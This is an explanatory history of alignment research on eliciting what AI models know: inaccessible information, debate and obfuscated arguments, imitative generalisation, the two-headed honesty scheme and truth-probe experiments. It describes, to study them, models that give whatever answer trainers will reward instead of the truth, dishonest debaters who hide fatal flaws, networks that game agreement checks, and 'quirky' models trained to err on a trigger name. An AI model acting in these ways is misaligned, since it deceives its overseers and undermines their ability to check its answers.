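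Other readers questioned whether M* is well defined. One noted that the instruction to respond honestly doesn't determine an answer, since a model must still choose which true things to say, how precisely, and with what caveats. Another suggested that "what Alice is really thinking" may have no single correct answer, in which case people should want a useful description of her instead of access to some hidden property. A later explainer, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, added that an honest model might still fail to convey what it has learned if its view of the world doesn't translate well into human terms. These objections don't make BAD acceptable, because a description can be plainly false even when there are many acceptable true ones. But the 300 units have to cover more than a dictionary, since the translation module also has to make choices that a human would endorse.

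### When inaccessible facts become dangerous

Christiano worried less about a model that can't describe Alice's mood than about competition. Suppose an AI can follow a plan that achieves its goals. An equally effective plan that keeps humans in a good position may well exist, but it is no use to them if they can't recognise it. He thought inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when three things are true.

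1. **People care about inaccessible facts.** They want others to be happy, not merely to smile on camera. Simple indicators also become unreliable once something has a reason to manipulate them.
2. **Inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage.** Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by comparing two options on some easily measured number. It would use up whatever it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.
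3. **Some AIs can use inaccessible facts to gain influence.** This can happen if an AI has a long-term goal that is accessible, such as its total reward over the next 50 years, which might transfer from its reward over the next 50 minutes.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. Things can go badly if any long-term goal that benefits from influence is accessible, whereas for things to go well, one particular quantity must be accessible, which is how well things are really going for people. Suppose there are 20 such goals and each independently has a 10% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one is accessible is about 88%, while the quantity people care about still has only a 10% chance. Christiano left for another discussion whether anyone would build an AI with such a goal, even by accident, and how bad the result would be.

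One commenter thought part of the second problem might be easier than it seemed. Resources are useful for many purposes, so one could measure a person's position by how well they could achieve a wide range of goals on average. The commenter conceded that this average is inaccessible, since it depends on what the person could do but won't. Christiano agreed that a way to access it would be progress, but he doubted that it covered everything, because people also need to stay safe and to be able to think clearly about what they want.

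Shah summarised the argument in the Alignment Newsletter and called the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thought of alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning keeps working when extended over long periods. But if human reasoning transfers in this way, the reasoning of AI systems probably does too. The main risk would then be an AI that applies its reasoning to the wrong goal, and the problem would again be how to build an AI that tries to do what people want.

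Shah's reading makes inaccessible information look less like a separate problem, but BAD is still a problem. BAD has the knowledge and misuses it, which is an example of the failure Shah thought would remain.

### The verdict on amplification and debate

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't be a complete solution, however far they were scaled up. For example, an assistant's good judgment about companies might depend on an internal quantity that was shaped by trial and error and that the assistant never learned to describe. The human can't find out that quantity by asking sub-questions, so it never appears in the answers that the next model learns from.

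He thought the difficulty extended beyond amplification. No approach that he knew of made much progress on it, at least in theory, so it was a candidate for the hard core of alignment. Amplification did address some other gaps between people and the agents they train, such as differences in speed, size and experience. He still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, but saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look totally different and make most of amplification's details obsolete.

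Dai asked whether this meant Christiano had become more pessimistic. Christiano had earlier hoped to use amplification to build an AI that would help people keep their influence over the future without first settling what they ultimately wanted. Dai guessed that even people's short-term preferences, as they would be after reflection, might now count as inaccessible. Christiano agreed, saying that those preferences depend on how good a situation actually is. But he wrote that the post "doesn't reflect me becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification or alignment overall". He was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, and he suspected they would be hard for other strategies too.

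Dai also wanted examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. Christiano gave one example, the question of which action would put him in the best position to flourish over the long term. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, the political situation, and whether someone is manipulating him or his surroundings. Dai had previously asked what would happen if users failed to realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano also counted that as part of the alignment problem, because if unaligned AIs recognise the resource's value and aligned ones don't, people have failed to build aligned AI that can compete.

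His denial of pessimism fits the verdict if he never expected amplification to be enough by itself. In 2019 he already thought it would need additional mechanisms, and a month after *Inaccessible Information* he published one, learning the prior. When someone later asked about the timing, he said he meant the June post more to clarify and explain than to announce a change of view.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy was less hopeful. In *Reviews 2020*, the Alignment Forum's collection of reviews from the winter of 2021–22, when its sister site LessWrong looked back at posts from 2020, she described amplification and debate as methods that work with an accessible substitute for what people want. Debate uses what would convince a human judge, and amplification by imitation uses what a human would come up with after thinking for a certain time. Relying on the substitute is a disadvantage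 even if nobody games it, because an AI that imitates human thought has to go through what a human would think of, while an AI designed to make paperclips can apply everything it knows directly to making them.

Christiano hoped that a method for extracting inaccessible information would remove this handicap. Kosoy thought it likely that safety and performance trade off against each other regardless, so such a method would either create a new way to attack the system or bring some other disadvantage. She hoped for a period when aligned superhuman AIs were in use and comparably powerful unaligned ones were not, so that people could set up defences. If her conjecture about the trade-off is right, competitiveness in Christiano's sense can't be achieved, and someone has to keep unsafe competitors away for a while.

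### Ways to get M* instead

Christiano saw no obvious way forward, but he listed several possible approaches. One relies on the difference between a straightforward model, which gives an answer because it is true, and a model that gives an answer because it will be rewarded. If weak models are straightforward, and nothing lies between the two kinds, perhaps a model could stay straightforward as it improves. He found such hopes brittle. He was a bit more optimistic about using the model from one stage of training to help check its successor.

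BAD has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, so just reporting the truth should take slightly less computation. Christiano didn't think trainers could simply choose the model that used the least computation instead of the simplest one, because their models would then be less competitive. A commenter also doubted that the difference was large, since an honest model still has to decide which truths are relevant and helpful, and that takes some of the same thought about the listener.

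Christiano considered keeping the model ignorant of its trainers, so that it couldn't predict what would please them. In the table above, this keeps the model in the columns where M* wins. He disliked any plan that relies on a smart model not understanding its own situation, because such a plan becomes more likely to fail as models improve. He would rather use random choices hidden from the model, or a smarter agent that the model can't simulate.

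Asking two models that can't communicate to agree on a story might also help, if the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. He thought this scheme was unlikely to work. Two copies of BAD could presumably agree just as easily on whatever the trainers would find most believable.

One reader proposed generating the hidden fact first. The trainers could decide what a made-up Alice is thinking, produce behaviour to match, and train a second model to recover the thought from M's internal response. They would then know the right answer in every training case, but for that reason BAD would also do well in all of them. The proposal therefore again depends on transfer, since what the second model learns must carry over to cases where nobody knows the answer.

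Another reader thought it was good for some information to be inaccessible. They would prefer a model that could predict when they needed medical supplies but couldn't reveal their thoughts to anyone. People might therefore object to a method for extracting hidden knowledge about them, even if it worked.

Christiano also thought that understanding even crudely what a model was doing might be enough to tell BAD from M*, but he knew of no concrete proposal for doing this. Machine learning is like a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of random shapes and another returns only a score for each, though no real chopstick factory works this way. Flint took the main lesson of the argument to be that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works, because no evaluation of its inputs and outputs can establish that it is honest.

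The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hoped to avoid the problem by finding another way to build powerful AI, and Christiano had summed up its approach as despair plus that hope. Flint also objected to this summary, saying that another way of building things was hardly mysterious, since people design aeroplanes and toothbrushes by understanding how they work.

Christiano agreed that design's record in other fields was a reason for hope, but in AI, search was far outperforming it. He was most optimistic about design if AI systems could become the designers, because design could then also benefit from large amounts of computing power. For the time being, he saw his job as preparing for the case where search wins. If that came to seem hopeless, he would fall back on design, ideally with evidence strong enough to persuade other researchers to do the same.

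Another participant pointed out that even if people hand-write a learning algorithm and understand every part of it, an AI that then reads a book will contain ideas that nobody put there, in a form that nobody designed. Flint agreed, and said he wanted people to design the outer architecture, which would probably still use search to explain its observations and make plans. The participant had spent most of their time on an architecture of this kind, and reported that its safety problems, including inaccessible information, were still very hard.

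## 2020 to 2021: learning what the model knows instead of reasoning it out

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano doubted that debate could reach facts that don't affect the result of any available check. Debate still seemed able to reach any fact supported by an argument, however long, if a human could follow each step. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Christiano and Beth Barnes, who worked with him at OpenAI, concluded that this was too optimistic. They had found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

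### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems about, for example, an iceberg or a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, often judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the debate problems hard. Another person, who knew no more physics than the judge and didn't see the debate, answered questions about what the wording of the problem meant.

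The dishonest debater could evade questions or steer attention away from weak points, so the researchers added structure to the debates. In each round the debaters made claims and objected to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

A debater could also make a vague claim early on and decide later what it had meant. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the claim and let the opponent question that copy, which wouldn't know what had been said since. In debates between humans, a teammate who had read only up to that point answered instead.

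Debates about probabilities needed a separate rule for choosing the winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. If each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the honest one averages about −0.10 and the exaggerator about −0.18.

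### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules did not stop the dishonest debater from hiding a flaw from herself as well as her opponent. Barnes and Christiano showed how with an example from logic. The debater has to defend a false statement F. She picks another statement A that she thinks has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

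Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because its condition isn't met. If A is true, the second claim is false. Neither debater knows which claim is false. The debater making these claims can defend each with two more, using a new statement each time, which gives four claims, one of them false. After 20 rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

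The honest debater may be certain that F is false but only able to say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. The prime-counting debate of 2018 avoided this problem because its perfect debaters know every count, which real debaters don't. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048 is composite, but nobody knows its prime factors. If a dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it, her opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which.

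Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the honest proof. They couldn't find a similar giveaway in the physics problems. Honest arguments there were also long, and one mistake could ruin them. Two of them had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument written out. Where those two arguments reached claims a judge could assess, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

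An expert might suspect the dishonest argument because problems set up that way usually turn messy. But her suspicion comes from having solved many problems, and she may be unable to justify it to the judge step by step.

The evidence consists of sample debates and diagrams of arguments, without win rates. Barnes also said they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples therefore show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed.

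The theoretical consequences are clearer. With perfect debaters, questioning saved copies extends debate beyond PSPACE to problems whose proofs are exponentially long. If the debaters have only modest computing power, Barnes and Christiano thought people could trust only conclusions with a proof short enough to write out in full. This is a severe limit because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, an argument that is short in an AI's own terms can be far too long in human terms. For example, if the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

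Amplification has the same problem when a question breaks down into sub-questions that the model can't answer. A tree of answers that leads to a wrong conclusion may look just like one that leads to a right one unless someone expands the whole tree. This undermined the two main candidates for a universal overseer. Barnes and Christiano would trust a large argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would hold unless it had many flaws.

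### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller subclaims. She earns more the further Bob's probability is from the one implied by his probabilities for the smaller subclaims, but only if she named the right direction. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's next set of probabilities.

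Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

But Bob could say the same about an honest argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can give each a 99% chance of being true, insist that exactly one is false, and reject the conclusion. So an honest Alice needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The 100-subclaim argument has ρ = 100. Another argument might conclude that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do.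 A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse that conclusion, so ρ = 4.

The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with d levels:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice can't do as well.** For any strategy of hers, there is a Bob who uses comparable computation and keeps her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

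Ignoring η, an Alice who answers 90% of questions correctly earns at most 90% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed to earn. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable. But Alice can lose with a true conclusion if she knows only unstable arguments for it.

Bob's computation is "comparable" only if each claim splits into a few subclaims, because the bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which grows about 17 million-fold as q goes from two to ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody would have. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this.

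*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits. In this version, Alice gives a yes-or-no answer to each subclaim, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

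For example, Alice says that most of 99 papers support a treatment because 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so picking one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. With three levels like this, Bob catches her in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Over 300 debates, he would catch her at least once with a probability of about 99%, whereas the full argument has 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides on every question. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the treatment, one error would reverse the result, so she loses even if she is right.

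Li and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best possible. A protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers needs roughly ρ^d questions. In the logic example, d = 20, and ρ = 2 because every claim rests on two others that must both be true. That gives 2^20 questions, one for every claim at the bottom. No such protocol can verify an honest argument of that shape much faster when each end point has a separate question.

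The new theory therefore supports the rule that Barnes and Christiano had guessed in 2020, and defines how robust an argument must be. It helps with conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but not with long chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could write mathematical steps as proofs for a computer to check. Both protocols also need an honest Alice who can break her knowledge into claims that a person can eventually judge.

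### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano supposed there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. For the second, they turned to "Learning the prior", an idea Christiano had published earlier in 2020. A prior is what a learner considers likely before it sees the data. A neural network has one in effect, because its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought this was the wrong prior because it fails to capture human beliefs. He wanted to replace it with a human one.

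*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explained a simplified version under a new name. Its example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some of the huskies are on grass, and the people labelling it don't know the breeds. A network trained on the first set may learn to label any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half as a husky. A human would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

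Imitative generalisation searches for the written instructions Z that maximise

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

- P(Z) is how plausible a human finds the instructions before seeing the data.
- P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a human who accepts the instructions gives to the label y for the photo x.
- The sum covers all the labelled photos.

Suppose the instructions about wolf-like dogs and the instructions about white pixels predict the labels equally well. If the human finds the first set 1,000 times as plausible, it scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But if the white-pixel instructions made the correct label on a photo twice as probable as the dog instructions did, they would gain log 2, or about 0.69, and ten such photos would be just enough to reverse the result.

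Humans can't rate millions of candidate instructions, so models learn to imitate their ratings:

1. One model learns to predict how plausible a human would find any Z, and another how probable a human would find a label given a photo and Z. In practice, people would compare pairs of options instead of naming probabilities.
2. A search looks for the Z with the highest total. As it moves to new kinds of instructions, people rate some of those too and the models keep learning.
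3. People use the best Z to label a sample of the second set of photos.
4. A final model learns from these labels and handles the rest of the second set.

Humans apply the instructions to huskies on grass, and the models only imitate human judgments on cases like those in their training data, so no model has to extend what it learned from one kind of photo to another.

BAD, the instrumental policy of 2020, predicts human answers, which is dangerous because those answers leave out the model's knowledge. If Z contains everything the model would have learned from the data, the predicted answers of people who use Z will include that knowledge. People also make their predictions from Z, so a plausible but useless Z gets a low score. By contrast, the explanations in Flint's story of the astronomers only had to be short and sound plausible.

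Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A complete Z might be too long for anyone to read, though amplification or debate could help people find the relevant parts. Searching through long texts is also hard, because gradient descent can't adjust words in small steps. She worried most that some knowledge may not fit into words at a reasonable length. Describing everything a vision model knows about images would take an enormous text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions for predicting protein folding.

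### When Z is a neural network

Barnes instead proposed making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears and that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the network and the notes together, and people use both to label photos.

She compared this with helping a blind person label images. Text instructions would have to explain how to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels. If the person instead had a network with notes on which parts respond to floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the network could do those calculations and the person could reason from the results.

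It is hard to make sure the notes are true. If a note calls the snow detector a "husky detector", people who trust it will label the training photos just as well, because every husky in them is on snow. The second term of the objective can't distinguish the false note from the true one, so the first term has to. A person might notice that the supposed husky detector responds without any signal from the parts that detect ears, tails or coats, and judge the note implausible.

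That works for a small network with familiar parts. In a large one, people may not understand the connections well enough to judge which notes are plausible, and many parts may not match any human concept. Even accurate notes might not give people access to everything the network has learned. This is the 2019 bridging problem again, with the notes as the proposed translation. AI assistants could help, and people would only have to judge whether a change to the notes made them more or less plausible as a whole. Barnes left open whether this would be enough.

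Microscope AI has the same difficulty. Under this proposal, researchers would train a network and study what it has learned, so that people could use the knowledge without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation would instead search directly for a form of the knowledge that people can use. Barnes noted that researchers at OpenAI had learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from a tool for viewing the insides of image networks. But she didn't know whether such tools could convey everything a network had learned, and both proposals depend on the knowledge having a form that people can read.

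### From a learned agent to what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained that ARC had moved on from debate and amplification because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if both worked well. In an appendix, they connected an older fear about AI, that training might produce an agent with its own aims, to the question of how people could read a model.

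They imagined a trained system that uses its model of the world to choose whatever plan will score best in training. Such a system could probably tell when it faced a situation that could never have come up in training, and might then behave very differently. Asking it questions and rewarding good answers wouldn't obviously help, because it could plan its answers too.

With imitative generalisation, developers could search for just the world model that an agent would contain, in a form people can use, instead of training the whole agent. Christiano and colleagues hoped that this would be an easier target, since a description of the whole agent has to include both the world model and the planning. People with AI assistants might then do the planning themselves and use the world model as effectively as the agent would have, so developers would not need to build the agent.

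This works only if people can tell what the world model represents. Finding the parts that correspond to human concepts is called ontology identification, and Christiano and colleagues treated it as the base case to solve before returning to learned agents. They didn't know whether learned agents would then be easy to handle or would still present most of the difficulty. Imitative generalisation doesn't solve the base case by itself, because the Z that predicts best may contain nothing that people recognise.

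## 2021: honest answers versus predicted human answers

Imitative generalisation relies on people to judge what the parts of a learned model mean. In mid-2021 Christiano went back to a simpler approach, in which one network learns both a model of the world and how to describe it in English. Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is happening, using only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano called this the naive training strategy in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to mention the merger when someone asks.

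Two policies can do equally well in this training. The intended policy translates the model's inferences into English. The instrumental policy, called BAD in 2020, gives whatever answer will score best, which here is its prediction of what a human would say. The two differ on questions that people would get wrong. For example, if someone is blackmailing Alice and no observer can tell, only the intended policy reports it.

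As with BAD, training might favour the instrumental policy because that policy reproduces people's mistakes in the training answers and needs no extra mechanism to put the model's knowledge into words.

### Two heads on one model of the world

To remove the simplicity advantage of predicting human answers, Christiano proposed a network with two heads, output sections that share one model of the world. The honest head translates the information in that model into answers, and the predicting head predicts what a human would answer. In his illustrative figures, the world model takes N bits to describe (about a trillion), the honest head 10,000 and the predicting head 1,000. Training that favors short descriptions would normally favor the instrumental policy, which uses the predicting head and takes N + 1,000 bits, over the intended policy, which uses the honest head and takes N + 10,000.

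The scheme instead treats the network as the product of two stages:

1. The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people. It keeps only versions in which the two heads agree on every training question.
3. That restriction saves bits. If one version in 1,024 passes, each version that passes becomes 1,024 times as probable as before, so specifying it takes ten fewer bits. The heads agree only if the modelled people use language correctly. If one version in 2^10,000 does so, the second stage costs N/2 − 10,000 bits.

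The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental policy. Normally the honest head's knowledge of language is redundant, because the model already contains people who speak it. Here that knowledge also narrows down what those people are like, which offsets what it adds to the total.

For a neural network, let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ₁ the parameters after the first stage and θ₂ those after the second. Training then looks for the θ₁ and θ₂ that maximise

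L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ)) dθ

L measures how well the network fits the training answers, and C measures how much the heads disagree. The two squared distances penalise complexity, and λ sets how strictly the heads must agree. The integral is small when few ways of completing θ₁ make the heads agree, so subtracting its logarithm credits the network with the bits saved. Calculating the integral exactly would require a new search for every θ₁. Christiano was fairly optimistic that training could avoid these searches by updating θ₁ and θ₂ in turn.

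The calculation depends on how rare correct language is among the possible people. If one version in 2^4,000 used language correctly, the scheme would save only 4,000 bits and the two-headed network would need N + 7,000. The scheme also cannot save more bits than the honest head takes, because a network can always make the heads agree by including a copy of one in the other, so at best the two policies need the same number of bits.

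To break the tie, Christiano imagined two ways of labelling the training questions. In the simple process, a person just answers. In the complex process, people also consult camera footage, other witnesses and AI assistants, which lets them catch some of the simple process's mistakes. The heads have to agree on a small set of questions that the simple process gets right. The first head also has to fit a larger set that includes some questions the simple process gets wrong, labelled with the corrected answers. Suppose predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000.

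| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, he hoped | Over 1,000 |

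A first head that predicts the simple process is ruled out because it gets the corrected questions wrong. The honest head then wins if the complex process is harder to predict and the two processes agree so easily that their agreement saves little.

None of this helps if the training answers contain errors that the model can see. But Christiano thought some errors were harmless. If a person miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden, and the model doesn't know about that chair either, its honest answer will match the wrong label, so training won't penalise it for honesty. He suggested showing people pairs of answers and recording a judgment only when they were confident that one was better. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* he wrote that he didn't think the modified algorithm had succeeded, though he was reasonably optimistic that something could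 deal with both problems.

### Attacks on the two-headed scheme

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) examines the scheme as a contest. A defender proposes a measure of simplicity under which the honest design should do at least as well as its rivals. An attacker then looks for a simpler design that fits the same data without answering honestly.

Hubinger first asked whether there was a problem to solve. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and he thought it very plausible that an honest head could reuse it. But reuse might be impossible if the model represents people neuron by neuron. And if the model stores people's language together with their mistakes, an honest head that copied the language would copy the mistakes too.

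Most of his attacks use the agreement check for something else. For example, a network could save bits by requiring its world model to be consistent with itself. Suppose this saves 5,000 bits. A dishonest network that includes only the 1,000-bit predicting head then needs N − 4,000 bits. An honest network can require both consistency and agreement between the heads, but the two savings may overlap. If together they save 12,000 bits instead of 15,000, the honest network needs N − 1,000 bits, which is more than the dishonest one.

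A more damaging attack uses the check to specify the world model. Christiano's version runs the check on the training data, so a network could use it to require that the second half of each video follow from the first. Very few world models meet this requirement, and those that do probably already contain people who use language correctly. Requiring the heads to agree then shortens the network's description by almost nothing.

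Hubinger's fix was to run the check on every possible input instead of only the training data. But an honest head should disagree with people on questions they don't understand, so the check has to skip those questions. A network can exploit this by modelling a person who understands nothing, which makes the check skip every question. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem. The modelled people could also avoid complicated events. For example, nobody in the training data has lived for a million years, so a network can save bits by modelling people who always choose not to live that long.

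He had partial answers to several of these attacks. One was to apply the check only to a set of basic facts that a network could identify without using its model of people. But he considered dataset conditioning essentially fatal to the original scheme, and rocks for brains essentially fatal to the repaired one. These arguments are about the lengths of hypothetical programs, and they assume that training finds the shortest one. They show that the savings Christiano calculated can disappear, but not that a real network would cheat in these ways.

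A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a different problem. A closed question such as "How many chairs are in the room?" has one honest answer, but an open question has many, and choosing among them depends on what the asker cares about. A head that always chose the same truths as a human would have to do something close to predicting the human. Christiano replied that the honest head could answer closed questions, and that people could use debate on top of it to decide which longer answer was best.

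In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he defined the answer of an idealised human as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the human has observed, and O(s) is what they would observe if the world were in state s. The human works out how likely each state is and answers accordingly. For example, they might say that a cat was in the room until recently but has probably left. At best, the two-headed scheme might teach an AI to give this answer instead of a real person's mistaken one. But the states s belong to the human's picture of the world, and the AI's picture may divide the world up differently.

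### Will honesty carry over?

Christiano had been discussing alignment with machine learning researchers for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly, without anything as elaborate as two heads. The argument for this view is that answering honestly is a natural rule to learn, because the machinery a model uses to put its knowledge into words on questions people can check should also work on the rest. However, predicting what people would answer is also a natural rule, and may be simpler.

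He thought researchers could start testing this at once, and *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes how. A language model trained on a lot of English and French text uses grammar, the meanings of words and the speaker's tone to predict the next word. Suppose its trainers speak no French. They can check its answers about grammar and meaning with a textbook and a dictionary, but not its answers about tone. They train it on the first two kinds of question, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. Since the model already uses tone to predict words, a failure would suggest that it isn't reporting information it has.

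Christiano didn't expect this to work without help. He would also reward answers about tone for being plausible and consistent with one another, which would leave only models that are "either telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano thought that strict enough plausibility checks might leave only a few scattered ways of answering, of which the truth could be the easiest to learn. The critic thought the training would instead allow a continuous range of answers between complete honesty and coherent nonsense. Christiano agreed with the critic that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation but not against helping people to check more answers, as amplification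 does.

He also expected models of that time to fail for ordinary reasons well before they learned the instrumental policy. Poor generalisation in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to say what its trainers believe.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Most of the early experiments used probes instead of asking the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any correct answers. It shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looks for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.

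Other features besides truth also have this property. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can instead learn whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found a related fault in another type of probe, which failed on statements with an added "not".

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models deliberately trained to give unreliable answers. They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. In the addition task, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice's name in the prompt and tested them on the hardest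 questions with Bob's.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On average, a probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one that followed the truth scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, reaching about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search closed 54%, but only 15% when they trained it on all the examples without labels, as its inventors had intended.

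This result is encouraging. On Alice's questions, "the correct answer" and "what this model will output" fit the training data equally well, and most probes learned something closer to the correct answer. But each model had learned its subject before a small adjustment taught it Bob's errors. A model trained from the start to match mistaken people might store its knowledge differently.

Later papers agree that truth probes generalise to some new questions but disagree about how far. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, including from simple statements to question answering. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi varied how many steps it takes to check a statement, using four models with two to nine billion parameters. Their simplest statements place a city in a country. Harder ones combine two such facts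 or give the number of cities on a list that are in a given country.

In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements also worked well on negated and combined ones if it read the middle or later layers. In some early layers it scored close to zero on negated statements because it classified nearly every true one as false. Counting was harder, and a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore held usable information about the longer lists that the probe trained on shorter lists had missed. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic also did poorly on three-step calculations, scoring below 0.65.

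Poulis and colleagues note that they read only the last token and that their harder statements are also longer. Their results concern how hard a statement is for the model, which can differ from how hard it is for people. A question could be easy for an AI and impossible for its overseer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of models performed on them. They found that training on only easy or only hard questions gave no consistent improvement across the whole range of difficulty.

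Methods that use no human labels have improved a good deal since 2022. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on a coherent set of labels that it generated itself. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about the same on average as one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

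Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual tests were too easy. They tried various methods on Llama 3.1, some with no labels and others trained on an easy task. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger, and one of the hard tasks was to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. They then added distractions unrelated to correctness.

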